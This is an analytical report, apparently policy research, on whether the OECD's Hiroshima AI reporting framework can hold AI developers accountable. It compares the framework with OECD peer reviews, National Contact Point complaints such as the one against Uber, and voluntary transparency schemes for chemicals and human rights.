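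Still, the reviews seem to have influenced the Act's content and probably its timing. The government opposed a separate offence of foreign bribery in December 2005 and again in March 2007. The Law Commission proposed one in November 2007, after the Working Group had ordered its extra review, and the Act included it. Once the scandal made reform urgent, the Group had a detailed list of the law's faults and kept asking about them every three months. Britain might well have gone on ignoring that list if there had been no scandal, but the reviews made it harder to pass a weaker law or let the matter drop again.

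The Working Group's Phase 3 report (OECD, 2012) examined how Britain was enforcing the convention, and a Phase 4 review followed.

### When peer pressure works

The British case is unusual, so it is a poor guide to what peer review normally achieves. Jongen compared the Working Group with two other anti-corruption reviews, the Council of Europe's Group of States against Corruption (GRECO) and the UN's Implementation Review Mechanism, which covers 183 states. In 2015 Jongen surveyed 558 officials who took part in them, of whom 272 responded, and also carried out 45 interviews. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

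| How far the review ... | Working Group on Bribery | GRECO | UN mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| exerts pressure between states | 2.92 | 2.69 | 2.30 |
| exerts public pressure | 2.61 | 2.61 | 2.10 |
| gives an accurate picture of states' performance | 2.96 | 3.07 | 2.68 |
| is free of political bias | 2.44 | 2.97 | 2.60 |
| promotes learning | 2.94 | 2.97 | 2.91 |

Officials thought they learned about equally from all three, but that the UN mechanism exerted much less pressure. Its design probably explains much of the difference. The state under review has to agree to its report, only a summary is published automatically, and the member states never discuss individual country reports together. One official told Jongen that its meetings were "just countries reading out statements". That could also describe the AI register, where companies publish statements and nobody questions them. If the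 comparison holds, companies could learn from the register but would feel little pressure from it.

These are the opinions of insiders, and Jongen did not measure whether countries changed their behaviour. In *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (2018), Jensen and Malesky tried to measure this for the bribery convention. Companies do not like to admit to bribery in self-reports, and a convention that punishes it makes them even less willing, so the researchers used a list experiment. Companies saw a list of activities and gave only the number they had engaged in. A randomly chosen group saw a list that also included bribery. Without requiring any company to confess, the difference between the two groups' averages gives an estimate of the share of companies that paid bribes.

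Jensen and Malesky found that after Phase 3 began in 2010, multinationals from countries in the convention reduced their bribery relative to competitors from countries outside it. This is the best evidence that reviewing states can change what companies do. But these companies also faced a growing risk of prosecution at home, so peer pressure on states worked through criminal law. The framework creates no similar risk for AI companies that report to the OECD.

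The Duke Center for International Development's *Did OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery* summarises less encouraging later work, based on a model and on survey data from Vietnam. It found that companies from outside the convention paid more bribes, enough to cancel out the reduction. Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026), in *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes*, call this effect leakage and link it to uneven compliance. Something similar could happen in AI if careful developers take on costs that rivals outside a scheme avoid, although answering a questionnaire costs much less than complying with an anti-bribery law.

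Evidence from other fields is modestly positive. Edwards (2013), in *Can economic surveillance make a difference*, studied OECD economic reviews of 24 randomly selected countries and concluded that they can lead to reform, even though only peer pressure backs the OECD's advice. In Tingley and Tomz's *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, survey experiments on national samples of Americans found that foreign criticism over the Paris Agreement made respondents more supportive of complying, and that it worked better against countries that had partly complied. That suggests shaming is most useful where a government has accepted the goal but is falling short of it.

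### Politeness, follow-up and the secretariat

In Jongen's survey, the Working Group scored highest for pressure between states and lowest for freedom from political bias. Officials said in interviews that friendly governments protect each other from recommendations that would be hard to carry out, and that neighbours or countries with similar legal systems go easy on one another. Several admitted to doing this themselves. The full meeting corrects some of this leniency, because delegates whose own countries have received a tough recommendation tend to insist that others receive it too. Reviews between equals may always have this weakness, because the examining countries know they will be reviewed themselves.

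Follow-up also varies widely. The Working Group made Britain report every quarter, but an aid donor may wait six years for its next full review. Even quarterly reporting cannot force a government to act. In 2008, almost nine years after the Working Group first urged Britain to change its law, the Canadian and French examiners noted with serious concern that Britain still had no firm timetable for doing so.

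The secretariat matters more than the word "peer" suggests. In Italy's aid review, the German and Icelandic examiners were government officials with other jobs, and a team of OECD analysts supported them throughout. Secretariat staff also develop and maintain the DAC's method in consultation with its members. This helps keep reviews consistent, but it also makes their quality depend on the secretariat's staffing and budget. Conzelmann (2023) compared three OECD peer reviews and found that the staff's influence varied between them.

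A review can also include all the right steps and still be too weak to matter. Conzelmann (2022) criticised a new peer review of the rule of law among EU governments because it gave each country little time, disclosed too little to outsiders and made no clear recommendations for individual countries. Without such recommendations, other governments and the public had nothing specific to press for.

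### Which steps the reporting framework has

The table compares the steps of an OECD peer review with what happens to a company's report under the framework.

| Step | Peer review of a state | Reporting framework | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | States agree on standards for themselves | G7 governments agreed on the Code for companies; the OECD does not judge answers against it | Weakened |
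| Self-assessment | The government answers a questionnaire | The company answers a questionnaire and attests to its accuracy | Kept |
| Evidence from others | Examiners hear from partners, businesses and civil society | The OECD may ask the company itself for more information | Missing |
| Visit | Examiners and secretariat staff meet officials and critics | None | Missing |
| Examiners | Officials from other states, usually two | None | Missing |
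| Draft report | The team assesses one country | The secretariat compares groups of companies without assessing any of them | Weakened |
| Debate | The state answers questions from other members | None | Missing |
| Publication | An assessment with recommendations | The company's own answers, in full | Weakened |
| Follow-up | Members check progress on the recommendations | A new report is due each year, but there are no recommendations to check | Weakened |

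The peer review steps missing from the AI framework would all come after a company submits its answers and before the OECD publishes them. At the same stage of the British review, the examiners noticed the unanswered questions, found the court documents and worked out what had gone wrong. In the first AI round, Anthropic answered most of the questions by referring readers to its website, and nobody had the job of asking for more.

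One advantage of the framework is that companies are supposed to report every year, while DAC aid reviews happen every five or six years. AI changes so quickly that a review on the DAC's timetable would often describe systems no longer in use.

### Could companies review each other?

The OECD presents the framework partly as a way to identify and spread good practices, and companies can read one another's reports. A developer that has never worked out how to stop an agent mid-task might find a useful method in a competitor's answer. This would be peer learning, which Jongen's results suggest can happen without much confrontation.

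If companies read each other's reports under the Hiroshima framework, that would not be peer review, because no company has to read another's report, give an opinion on it or respond to an opinion on its own. Companies also don't take turns as reviewer and reviewed. Meta can study what OpenAI and Anthropic have written without filing a report itself.

It is also unclear who a company's peers would be. *Peer pressure and peer learning in multi-stakeholder initiatives* (2018), from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), notes that the word "peers" implies a degree of equality. States differ enormously in power, but all are governments with roughly the same responsibilities under a treaty. The 40-person company in Osaka is a customer of the firm whose language model it uses, and the two have different responsibilities. SAIIA's definition of peer review allows a "specifically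 designated" institution to carry out the examination in place of other states, so a mixed panel might be possible, although the definition was written for reviews of states.

In a real peer review of the Osaka company, two other firms that build agents might read its report, along with comments from hotels and guests. They would visit, ask to see the agent's logs, and try to find out whether the human approval the company describes happens in practice. The company would then answer questions from all the other participants and receive recommendations, with another visit a year or two later.

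If AI companies reviewed each other's reports, they would see competitors' trade secrets and might use the review to harm a rival. States also have conflicting interests. Each government in the bribery convention wants the others to prosecute their exporters, because its own exporters lose contracts to companies that pay bribes. That rivalry gives the reviewers a reason to be strict. AI companies could have a similar reason to insist on one another's safeguards, but they could just as easily agree to be lenient, as friendly governments do. Someone without a stake in the outcome, probably the secretariat, would have to oversee the process, but the OECD has ruled out assessing the substance of reports.

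### The OECD does assess countries on AI

The OECD is less reluctant to assess governments. The OECD (2024) assessed how countries were implementing its Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence. It went further in February 2026 with the OECD.AI Index (OECD, 2026), which measures national AI capabilities and tracks countries' progress on the Recommendation. The Index combines existing OECD indicators with new ones.

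The Index relies on indicators instead of examiners and debate, so it is not a peer review either. But it does compare countries' performance with an agreed standard, which the OECD refuses to do for companies. Five of the Recommendation's ten principles are recommendations to governments, on matters such as research investment and preparing workers, and the OECD organised the Index around these. The Index leaves out the other five, which apply most directly to developers. They concern how AI systems should behave and how the people who build and run them should act, for instance on safety and transparency.

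There are practical reasons for the difference. Governments adopted the Recommendation, and as members they expect the OECD to assess them. Much of the information about national policy is public, while checking a company's safeguards would require access to its systems. Companies can also leave a voluntary scheme at any time, and many of the first participants opposed ranking. But these reasons do not justify refusing every kind of assessment. Even without access to a company's systems, the secretariat could point out that an answer is vague or conflicts with something the company has published elsewhere.

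The OECD's bribery examiners are similarly cautious about judging companies. Those who severely criticised Britain over BAE stressed that they were not addressing the merits of any specific case. They judged how the state had handled the allegations and left the company to British prosecutors. Complaints against companies under the OECD's guidelines for multinationals likewise go to national bodies. A review of AI in this tradition would examine governments, for example by asking what Japan or Canada had done to get its developers to follow the Code. Klein and Patrick proposed a body of roughly that kind in 2024. Because almost all of the Code's expectations fall on companies, the reviewers would first have to agree on what a government is supposed to do.

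## OECD instruments addressed to companies

The Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which OECD governments adopted in 1976, are recommendations to companies on human rights, labour, the environment, bribery, consumer protection and other matters. In the latest revision, in 2023, governments added expectations about how companies develop, sell and use technology. In 2026 the OECD published guidance on AI that draws on the Guidelines. It had also run a reporting scheme for technology companies before it took on the Hiroshima framework.

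### A binding promise about voluntary rules

Governments address the Guidelines to every multinational operating "in or from" their territory, so companies do not sign them and cannot exclude themselves. Observance is voluntary for companies and not legally enforceable, but governments make a "binding commitment" to further the Guidelines' effectiveness (OECD, 2023).

The OECD's *Decision of the Council on the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises* (2000), also revised in 2023, sets out what that commitment involves. Each government must set up a National Contact Point to promote the Guidelines and handle complaints about companies. It must also staff and fund the Contact Point, as far as its budget allows, and take part in periodic peer reviews of the Contact Points.

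Fifty-two countries now have a Contact Point, according to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026). In 20 of them, the Contact Point is an official or a team in a single ministry. Other Contact Points include several ministries, business and union representatives, or outside experts.

The Hiroshima framework instead places obligations on participating companies, which accept conditions such as the annual update. G7 governments do not have to set up any domestic mechanism to promote the Code or hear complaints about it.

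### From complaint to final statement

Any interested person or organisation from any country can file a complaint, which the OECD calls a "specific instance". If it concerns several countries, their Contact Points agree on which will lead. The lead Contact Point hears from both sides and decides whether the issues deserve further examination. If they do, it offers its "good offices", usually mediation, which takes place only if both sides agree.

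The Contact Point ends every case with a public statement, even if it rejected the complaint or the company refused to take part. If the parties don't reach an agreement, the statement should include recommendations where relevant. The Contact Point may also say whether the company observed the Guidelines, if national law and its own procedures allow this. It can then follow up on what the company has done.

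The OECD's Investment Committee, which oversees the system, can clarify what the Guidelines mean but "shall not reach conclusions on the conduct of individual enterprises". The secretariat's refusal to assess AI companies' reports is therefore consistent with a long-standing OECD rule. However, the Hiroshima framework has no equivalent of the national bodies that can judge companies' conduct under the Guidelines.

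### The complaint against Uber

In April 2021 the International Alliance of App-Based Transport Workers (IAATW), a trade union, filed a complaint about Uber with the Dutch Contact Point. According to the OECD's case record, the union alleged that Uber had failed to look into risks to its drivers' safety, pay and working hours, and objected to how the company blocked and deactivated drivers' accounts. The problems had arisen in at least seven countries, including Costa Rica, India and South Africa. The Dutch Contact Point took the lead because drivers in several of these countries contract with a Dutch Uber company.

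The Contact Point accepted the case in 2022. Both sides accepted its offer of good offices, but no mediation took place because they could not agree on terms. The Contact Point published its final statement in May 2025, more than four years after the complaint.

The Contact Point found that Uber had fallen short in three ways. The company had not dealt properly with the risk that drivers earned less than a living wage. Its deactivation practices did not meet the standards for transparency, non-discrimination and grievance handling, which was a particular concern given the risks of algorithmic decisions and the allegations of racial bias. Uber had also not involved drivers enough in decisions that affected them. The Contact Point made recommendations on all three points and planned to follow up on them a year later.

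*Due Diligence and the Solo Self-Employed* (van der Neut, 2025) points out that the Contact Point could not award damages or order Uber into mediation. But its findings could still hurt the company's reputation, appear in audits of its social and environmental record, or give campaigners leverage. Drivers could also cite them in a civil case, where a judge may have to decide what a loosely worded legal duty requires. In an IAATW (2025) press release, the union's president, Biju Mathew, said there was "much that is valuable" in the statement.

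Data protection law produced a very different result on one of the same issues. In 2020 a French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for suspending and deactivating drivers with no human involvement, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case. Uber disputes this, saying it never automated permanent deactivations, and calls the fine disproportionate, according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber*.

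The legal route took about six years, longer than the complaint to the Contact Point, although the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber twice during that time over other parts of the drivers' complaint. The Contact Point covered more issues, including pay and consultation, as well as drivers far outside the EU, but only the data protection authority could fine Uber.

### How often complaints lead anywhere

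The Contact Points took six years to receive their first 100 complaints. The total passed 500 in 2019. In 2025 they received 120, more than double the previous annual record of 58. Individuals filed 71% of the new complaints.

The OECD's figures for 2025 show how few cases end in agreement:

| Outcome of cases closed in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rejected after the initial assessment | 26 |
| Concluded with an agreement | 7 |
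| Concluded without an agreement | 23 |
| Total | 56 |

In seven of the 23 cases without an agreement, the Contact Point gave a view on whether the company had observed the Guidelines, and each time it said the company had not. Mediation took place in 40% of accepted cases, up from 32% in 2024, but a quarter of the mediated cases led to agreement, down from 57% in 2024 and 73% in 2023. The average concluded case took 29 months, about twice the 12 to 14 months the OECD considers appropriate.

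Follow-up is weaker still. Contact Points had planned it for 16 of the cases they concluded in 2024, but in 2025 they reported following up on recommendations in only six cases. In two of these, the company had done everything the Contact Point recommended, in two it had done nothing, and in the other two the Contact Point recorded the parties' views without reaching a conclusion. This is probably partly because the average Contact Point has fewer than two full-time staff.

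OECD Watch, a network that represents civil society groups at the OECD, examined 250 complaints from the complaint system's first 15 years and found that they almost never led to companies being held accountable, according to SOMO's *OECD watchdog calls for reform of failing complaint system*. In its *Annual analysis of community and NGO-led National Contact Point complaints* (2026), the network accepts that many complaints have contributed to remedies and changed business practices, but says that Contact Points perform unevenly and that companies will not act responsibly without binding regulation. Ingrams argues in *The 2023 update of the OECD Guidelines sets stronger standards for companies* that the latest revision asked more of companies but largely left governments free to decide whether to improve their Contact Points.

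Employers defend the system within limits. Business at OECD's *The OECD Guidelines for MNEs on RBC* (2024) says responsible conduct is in the interest of business, but insists that the Guidelines stay "practical and manageable". In their *Joint Statement* (2024), BIAC, TUAC and OECD Watch, which represent business, unions and civil society, drew attention to ministers' call for Contact Points to have the people and money they need.

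The best argument for the system is that a case can have an effect even if it ends without a formal agreement. In 2022 the British Contact Point found that Bonsucro, which certifies sugar producers, had breached the Guidelines when it readmitted a Thai member accused of human rights violations in Cambodia. The parties had failed to agree during the case. They resumed talks in January 2025, a few months after the Contact Point followed up with them, and later reported a settlement. The settlement came more than five years after the complaint was made in March 2019.

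### Reporting on terrorist content

In March 2019 a terrorist murdered 51 people in Christchurch, New Zealand, and livestreamed the attack. In 2020 the OECD studied the 50 most popular online platforms and found that only five published reports on how they dealt with terrorist and violent extremist content. It also found that those five differed substantially in what they reported and how.

The closest precedent for the Hiroshima framework is the OECD's Voluntary Transparency Reporting Framework, a web portal launched on 3 May 2022 where platforms could submit standardised reports and the public could read them. According to the OECD's announcement, more than 100 experts helped develop it over two years, and all 38 OECD members supported it. The questionnaire covered 12 main topics and was meant to suit services of any size.

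The OECD reused most of the earlier scheme's design for the Hiroshima framework, including the aim of sparing companies from reporting the same things differently to each government. The 2022 announcement of the earlier scheme contains no mention of checks on the reports or penalties for false ones. The main difference is that the earlier scheme set a baseline for transparency, whereas companies use the Hiroshima questionnaire to report how they apply a code of conduct.

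The OECD planned to add more advanced questions and metrics, and to extend the scheme to child sexual abuse material. It is unclear whether the portal is still active or how many platforms have filed through it. The OECD's regular benchmarking studies do not answer these questions, because they count all reports on terrorist content, wherever companies publish them. Among the 50 most popular services, the number issuing such reports rose from five in 2020 to 11 in 2021 and 15 in 2022, according to the OECD's *Transparency reporting on terrorist and violent extremist content online 2022*. It reached 17 in 2023, the slowest growth since the counts began, according to the fourth study in the series, *Transparency reporting on terrorist and violent extremist content online*.

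The largest increase therefore came before the portal opened. There is no sign that the portal sped up reporting, although growth might have slowed even more without it. The OECD also tracks the 50 services that spread the most terrorist content, most of which are not among the most popular. In 2023, only six of these services published reports, down from eight the year before. Voluntary reporting was least common where the problem was greatest, which is a worrying precedent for a register that major AI developers can choose not to join.

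### The Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI

The OECD released this guidance in February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit. It is also voluntary, and it explains how companies can apply the Guidelines to AI. Due diligence here means a continuing effort to find and deal with harm that a company causes, contributes to or is linked to through its business partners. The OECD divides it into six steps:

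1. Build responsible conduct into policies and management systems.
2. Identify and assess actual and possible harms.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce them.
4. Track whether this works.
5. Communicate what the company has done.
6. Provide or help with a remedy where appropriate.

The OECD addresses far more companies here than in the Hiroshima framework. The first group supplies inputs, including data, computing power and investment. The second designs, builds, deploys and operates AI systems, and the third uses AI in any line of business. The booking-agent company in Osaka belongs in the second group and its hotel customers in the third. The OECD expects all of them to carry out due diligence in proportion to their size and to how severe the harm could be.

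The sixth step, making amends to people harmed by an AI system, has no real counterpart among the Code's 11 actions. The OECD also goes further than the Code on consultation, asking companies to consult workers and others at risk before making major decisions and to respond to what they say.

In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch calls the guidance useful but is disappointed that the final text does not identify AI's many risks to people and the environment. The OECD had chosen a "risk-agnostic" approach so that the text would not go out of date. That concern is reasonable because AI changes so fast, but the approach leaves each company to decide which risks count, and a company may not be the best judge of the harm it does to others.

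The OECD describes the Hiroshima framework as aligned with the guidance. The most obvious link is the fifth step, because a published report is one way for a company to communicate how it handles risk. The OECD also expects Contact Points to find the guidance useful when they decide complaints about alleged violations of the Guidelines, so a Contact Point could judge a company's conduct against the guidance even if the company never agreed to follow it. Australia's Contact Point (AusNCP) is already promoting the guidance to businesses in *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026).

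### The four instruments compared

| | Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises | Terrorist-content framework | AI due diligence guidance | Hiroshima framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who commits | Governments, to promote the Guidelines and run Contact Points | Nobody; OECD members support it | Nobody beyond the Guidelines; governments back it | Companies, to the Code if they want a place in the listing |
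| Who reports | Contact Points, to the OECD each year | Online platforms that choose to | Companies communicate with the public and those affected; nothing goes to the OECD | Companies and other organisations that choose to |
| Who may complain | Any interested person or organisation | No procedure announced | Anyone who can complain under the Guidelines | No published procedure |
| Who judges | The Contact Point, if its rules allow | Nobody designated | The Contact Point, using the guidance as an aid | Nobody designated |
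| What follows | A public statement, recommendations and perhaps follow-up | Publication | The same as under the Guidelines | Publication; possible removal from the listing |

The two reporting schemes produce regular information but give nobody a way to contest it. The Guidelines do, but a Contact Point examines a company's conduct only after someone complains.

### Is the Hiroshima framework the first of its kind?

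The Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework is the first OECD instrument to ask developers of advanced AI to report publicly on how they apply an international code written for them. The public listing of companies that have committed to the code is also new.

The OECD had already used the same method, a voluntary questionnaire and a public portal, for online platforms three years before the Hiroshima reporting framework. Companies in the UN Global Compact had been reporting on broad principles of conduct for much longer. The OECD had also already tried to influence how companies manage the risks of technology, since governments added technology risks to the Guidelines in June 2023, four months before the G7 agreed the Code.

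The framework provides less accountability than the complaint procedure OECD governments created in 2000. This may have been necessary to persuade companies to take part, since they can leave a voluntary register but cannot opt out of the Guidelines. Still, the OECD could have mentioned the Contact Points in the framework's rules as a place to take complaints, without having to judge any company itself.

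### Could a complaint reach an AI developer?

If a developer reports that it monitors all its AI agents, and one of them then causes harm while the monitoring is off, someone affected could probably already complain to a Contact Point. The company need not have agreed to anything, and the harm could have happened anywhere, as long as the company is based or operates in one of the 52 countries.

The complaint could not be based on the Code, because Contact Points apply the Guidelines. The strongest argument would probably be poor due diligence, the issue complainants raised most often in 2025. The company's report would be useful evidence that the company knew of the risk and had named the safeguard it then failed to use. The complainant could also argue that the report misled the public, under the Guidelines' chapters on disclosure and consumer interests. A mismatch between the report and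 the company's practice might not be enough on its own, because the practice could have changed since the company filed the report.

This route could also apply to companies that are not in the register. In September 2025 the French Contact Point found that Shein, a fashion retailer founded in China and headquartered outside the adhering countries, had not observed several provisions of the Guidelines. A Chinese AI developer doing business in France could presumably face a similar complaint, although it cannot file a report under the Hiroshima framework.

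It matters which Contact Point handles a complaint, because only seven have said in the past three years whether a company observed the Guidelines. A complainant who wants a clear finding may not get one. The Contact Point in the company's home country usually leads, so the American one would probably handle a complaint about OpenAI or Anthropic. In December 2021, 16 Rohingya complained to the Irish Contact Point about Facebook's role in the 2017 violence in Myanmar. The case moved to the American Contact Point in June 2022, and OECD Watch still lists its status as "filed".

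The OECD's report on the 2025 cases does not identify any case against an AI developer. It notes that complaints about information and communication companies, a category that includes AI firms, were nearly double their historical average, and that the new guidance may change the Contact Points' role.

A Contact Point's public statement could also serve as the finding the OECD needs before it can remove a company from the listing for acting inconsistently with its report. But the secretariat might have to wait for that statement. At the average pace of 2025, a complaint filed in December 2026 would end in May 2029, and by then the company should have replaced the disputed report at least twice.

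## Transparency: whether publishing reports changes what companies do

Nobody judges a company's report under the framework, so any effect on how the company manages AI has to come from the people who read the report or the work of writing it. Other transparency regimes, standing arrangements that try to change conduct by making information about it public, also rely on readers. Fung, Graham and Weil gave the best-known account of how they work in *Full Disclosure* (2007), which covers policies such as restaurant hygiene grades and nutrition labels. They describe a cycle in which new information changes what users choose, and the organisations that disclosed it notice and respond. Applied to the framework, the argument has four premises:

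1. The reports contain information that readers lacked.
2. Readers notice the information and understand it.
3. They act on it, for example by choosing a different supplier.
4. Companies change their conduct in response.

Suppose a hotel is choosing between the Osaka company's booking agent and a rival product. The Osaka company has reported that a person approves large refunds, and the rival has reported no such control. The hotel reads both reports, buys the Osaka product and tells the rival why. The rival then adds an approval step. If the hotel doesn't read the reports or can't tell them apart, nothing changes. Fung, Graham and Weil argue that disclosure works best when the information fits into a decision people are already making, as when a diner sees a hygiene grade in a restaurant window. The hotel manager, by contrast, would have to know that the OECD has a register and look up both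 suppliers.

Writing a report can also change what a company does, even if nobody reads it. A company that has to explain who can stop a release may realize that it has never decided who can, and then choose someone.

### What companies disclose without a common format

Whether the reports add new information depends on what companies would otherwise publish. *Unmitigated*, a study by the research group MIT FutureTech, examines public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. The researchers collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and recorded which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged. A language model did the first round of coding, and people reviewed the result for every company and risk.

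Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risks. Among the largest 1,000, the researchers estimate that 62% acknowledged none, plus or minus about eight percentage points. The top 100 most often acknowledged the risks of discrimination (41 companies), weapons and cyberattacks (35) and fraud (29).

The researchers compared these results with the judgements of 272 experts and found no clear relationship between how severe a risk was and how often companies acknowledged it. None of the 100 largest companies mentioned the concentration of power in those who control AI, or developers racing each other at the expense of safety, although the experts put both among the five most severe risks. Of these companies, 13 build general-purpose AI, and 11 of those acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment. Companies were somewhat more likely to acknowledge the risks their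 own industry was most exposed to.

The study measures what companies disclose, and a company may manage a risk without writing about it. It also excludes model cards, in which developers describe individual systems, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly traded. Still, it suggests that the public would learn more about a typical large company's AI from a completed OECD questionnaire than from anything the company now publishes.

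The reports add the least information about leading developers, the companies people most want to know about, because these developers already publish a lot. Anthropic's first report mostly linked to existing material. MIT FutureTech found that 71 of the 100 largest companies described some measure against AI risks but rarely said which risk it addressed. The questionnaire leaves part of this gap open, since version 2.0 has no question about which risk each measure addresses. The researchers propose that all large companies report on a short common list of risks, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, and add the risks of their industry, such as fraud for banks, and of their role, such as interactions between agents for firms that deploy them.

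### Who companies think they are writing for

*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) provides the best evidence on why companies report. It draws on interviews in April and May 2025 with people at 11 of the first 19 organisations to file, seven Japanese and four American. Most interviewees had drafted their company's report. They spoke anonymously and gave their own views, not their company's, usually for 30 to 45 minutes. In June, most of them also attended a meeting at the University of Tokyo with Japanese officials and academics.

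The interviewees had five audiences in mind. The table compares what they hoped to gain from each with the evidence that the audience uses the reports.

| Audience | What companies hoped to gain | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| International bodies | Recognition, and a way to show they follow emerging global norms | The OECD analyses the reports and revised the questionnaire after the first round |
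| Governments and regulators | Trust, and influence over future rules | No known decision that relied on a report |
| Business customers and partners | Clearer contracts and responsibilities | Suppliers say the reports are useful to customers; no known figures on purchases |
| The general public, including shareholders and job-seekers | Trust and a better reputation | Little sign that the public knows of the framework |
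| The company's own staff | A shared understanding of who does what | Interviewees describe better coordination |

These differences help explain why the reports are uneven. A company writing for another company's engineers will describe its testing in technical detail, while one writing for students who might apply for jobs will use familiar examples. Ema and colleagues suggested that each company state its intended audience at the start of its report. This would at least tell other readers why they may find the report hard to follow.

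Even readers who find the register can have trouble understanding the reports. Ema and colleagues noticed that companies use words such as "safety" and "quality" in different senses, and they planned a glossary. Some interviewees thought the longest reports were too long to read and suggested a word or page limit. Several also said that people in their own organisations did not understand what the framework was for, which makes it unlikely that their customers do.

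### Buyers, investors and regulators

Business customers are probably the most likely to act on a report, because they already question suppliers before signing a contract. Paula Goldman, who is responsible for ethical AI at the software company Salesforce, argues in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (2026) that countries' differing definitions of risk and transparency create trouble for companies, and that a common framework and vocabulary would help. This is plausible for a company like Salesforce, which sells AI agents to businesses in many countries. But Salesforce was one of the first companies to report and helped with version 2.0 of the framework, so it has reasons to speak well of it.

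Stronger evidence would be a tender that asked bidders for a report, or a customer rejecting a supplier after reading its report. There appear to be no public examples of either. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues were still recommending that governments and large corporate users of AI consider favouring suppliers with good reports when they award contracts or funding, which suggests the practice was rare or nonexistent.

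Investors could put more pressure on companies than most customers can. One of the Tokyo interviewees said that recognition from shareholders and institutional investors could be a strong driving force, and Ema and colleagues noted that such investors had earlier pushed companies to take social responsibility more seriously. *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?*, a post on the OECD's AI website, describes investors as only beginning to treat trustworthy AI as material to a business. In December 2025 an advisory committee to the US Securities and Exchange Commission called American companies' disclosures on AI "uneven and inconsistent", according to *Unmitigated*. The OECD's register could help meet the demand for better information, but it covers few of the companies a pension fund would hold shares in.

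Public reports are less useful to regulators, who often need information that companies will not publish. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers tell governments about current and upcoming training runs, and report safety incidents and near misses to governments, independent experts and one another. Developers would receive other developers' information only if they contributed their own. Anyone can read the OECD's register, so companies can learn from it without contributing, and contributors have good reason to leave out anything sensitive.

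People can also act on a report without making AI safer. When the OECD launched version 2.0, its deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, said that sharing practices would "contribute to the adoption of AI across industries, sectors and firms of all sizes", in the words of the OECD (2026) press release. Reports could increase adoption just by reassuring customers. A hotel might buy its first booking agent because the supplier had filed a report, even though the supplier had not changed the product.

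### Writing the report as a way to improve

Companies speak most favorably about the internal effects of preparing their reports. Many of the Tokyo interviewees said the questionnaire made departments coordinate and gave them a shared understanding of who was accountable for what. Some companies mainly rearranged what they had already published, while others had to collect new information and write new documents. *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework*, a July 2025 presentation by Ema and colleagues, adds that companies had not always documented their internal practices. Writing these practices down is a modest improvement, because new staff can then follow them and managers can notice when staff don't.

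Participants told both the OECD and Bogen and colleagues much the same thing. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also promotes these benefits on its *Reporting Framework* page, but it is repeating the OECD's findings. All of these accounts come from the same small group of organisations, and mostly from people whose job was to produce the report and who would naturally like to think the effort was worthwhile.

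The Tokyo sample was also mostly big companies. The eight organisations that Ema and colleagues could not interview in time included a preparatory school and the tiny Romanian firm MGOIT. Small firms might benefit more from reporting because they start with fewer procedures, or less because one person can fill in the form without consulting anyone.

Interviewees described benefits for coordination and reflection. Ema and colleagues do not report that any company added a safeguard, delayed a release or withdrew a product because of something it discovered while answering the questionnaire. Those are the changes that would make an AI system safer, and they may have happened without coming up in a short interview.

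Version 2.0 makes reporting easier but may weaken this route. The OECD estimates that the new form takes about three to four hours to complete, which is reasonable for the company in Osaka. But if the main benefit came from having to find colleagues, agree on an answer and write it down, a form that one person can finish in an afternoon will produce less of that benefit.

Ema and colleagues have tried to preserve the benefit with the *HAIP Handbook* (2025), a guide for companies that includes a worksheet. They hope it will help organisations treat AI governance as "a living culture" instead of paperwork. They therefore promote the framework as well as study it, which matters when weighing their claims about its benefits.

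The 16 organisations that have filed twice should offer a better test, since readers can check whether their practices changed between reports, but the questionnaire changed too. If a company ticks a control in 2026 that it did not mention in 2025, it may have introduced the control, or the OECD may have asked about it for the first time. The 2027 reports should allow a fairer comparison if the OECD keeps the questionnaire stable.

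### Voluntary codes for chemicals and human rights

Older schemes have existed long enough for researchers to measure what companies did after joining. The American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after the Bhopal disaster damaged its reputation. Members of the industry's main association promised to follow safety and environmental codes, but in the early years no outsider checked whether they did, and the association did not punish those that failed.

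*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions figures that American plants must report to the government. Members did not reduce their emissions faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because companies can benefit from a programme's reputation while doing little to earn it.

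The study was possible only because a law had created a separate record of emissions. No comparable record exists for AI. To find out whether companies in the OECD's register have fewer incidents than others, researchers would need a reliable count of incidents for both groups, and companies outside the register have no general duty to supply one.

The UN Global Compact is closer to the framework in design, because its members commit to broad principles and publish regular reports on their progress. In *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (2015), Berliner and Prakash used data on almost 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010 to study its effects, controlling for factors that might lead a company to join. They found that members performed worse than non-members on the costly and fundamental aspects of human rights and environmental protection, and improved only on more superficial ones.

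This is strong evidence that outsiders can learn little about a company's conduct from its membership. It does not prove that joining made companies worse, because a company expecting criticism has more reason to join, and statistical controls may not fully account for that.

The Compact has delisted thousands of companies for failing to file required reports. This removes members that have lost interest, but a company with a poor record can keep its place by reporting on time. If the secretariat strictly applied the OECD's rule on overdue reports, the register would likewise become more current, but the companies in it would not become more careful.

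### What a legal duty to report achieved in Britain

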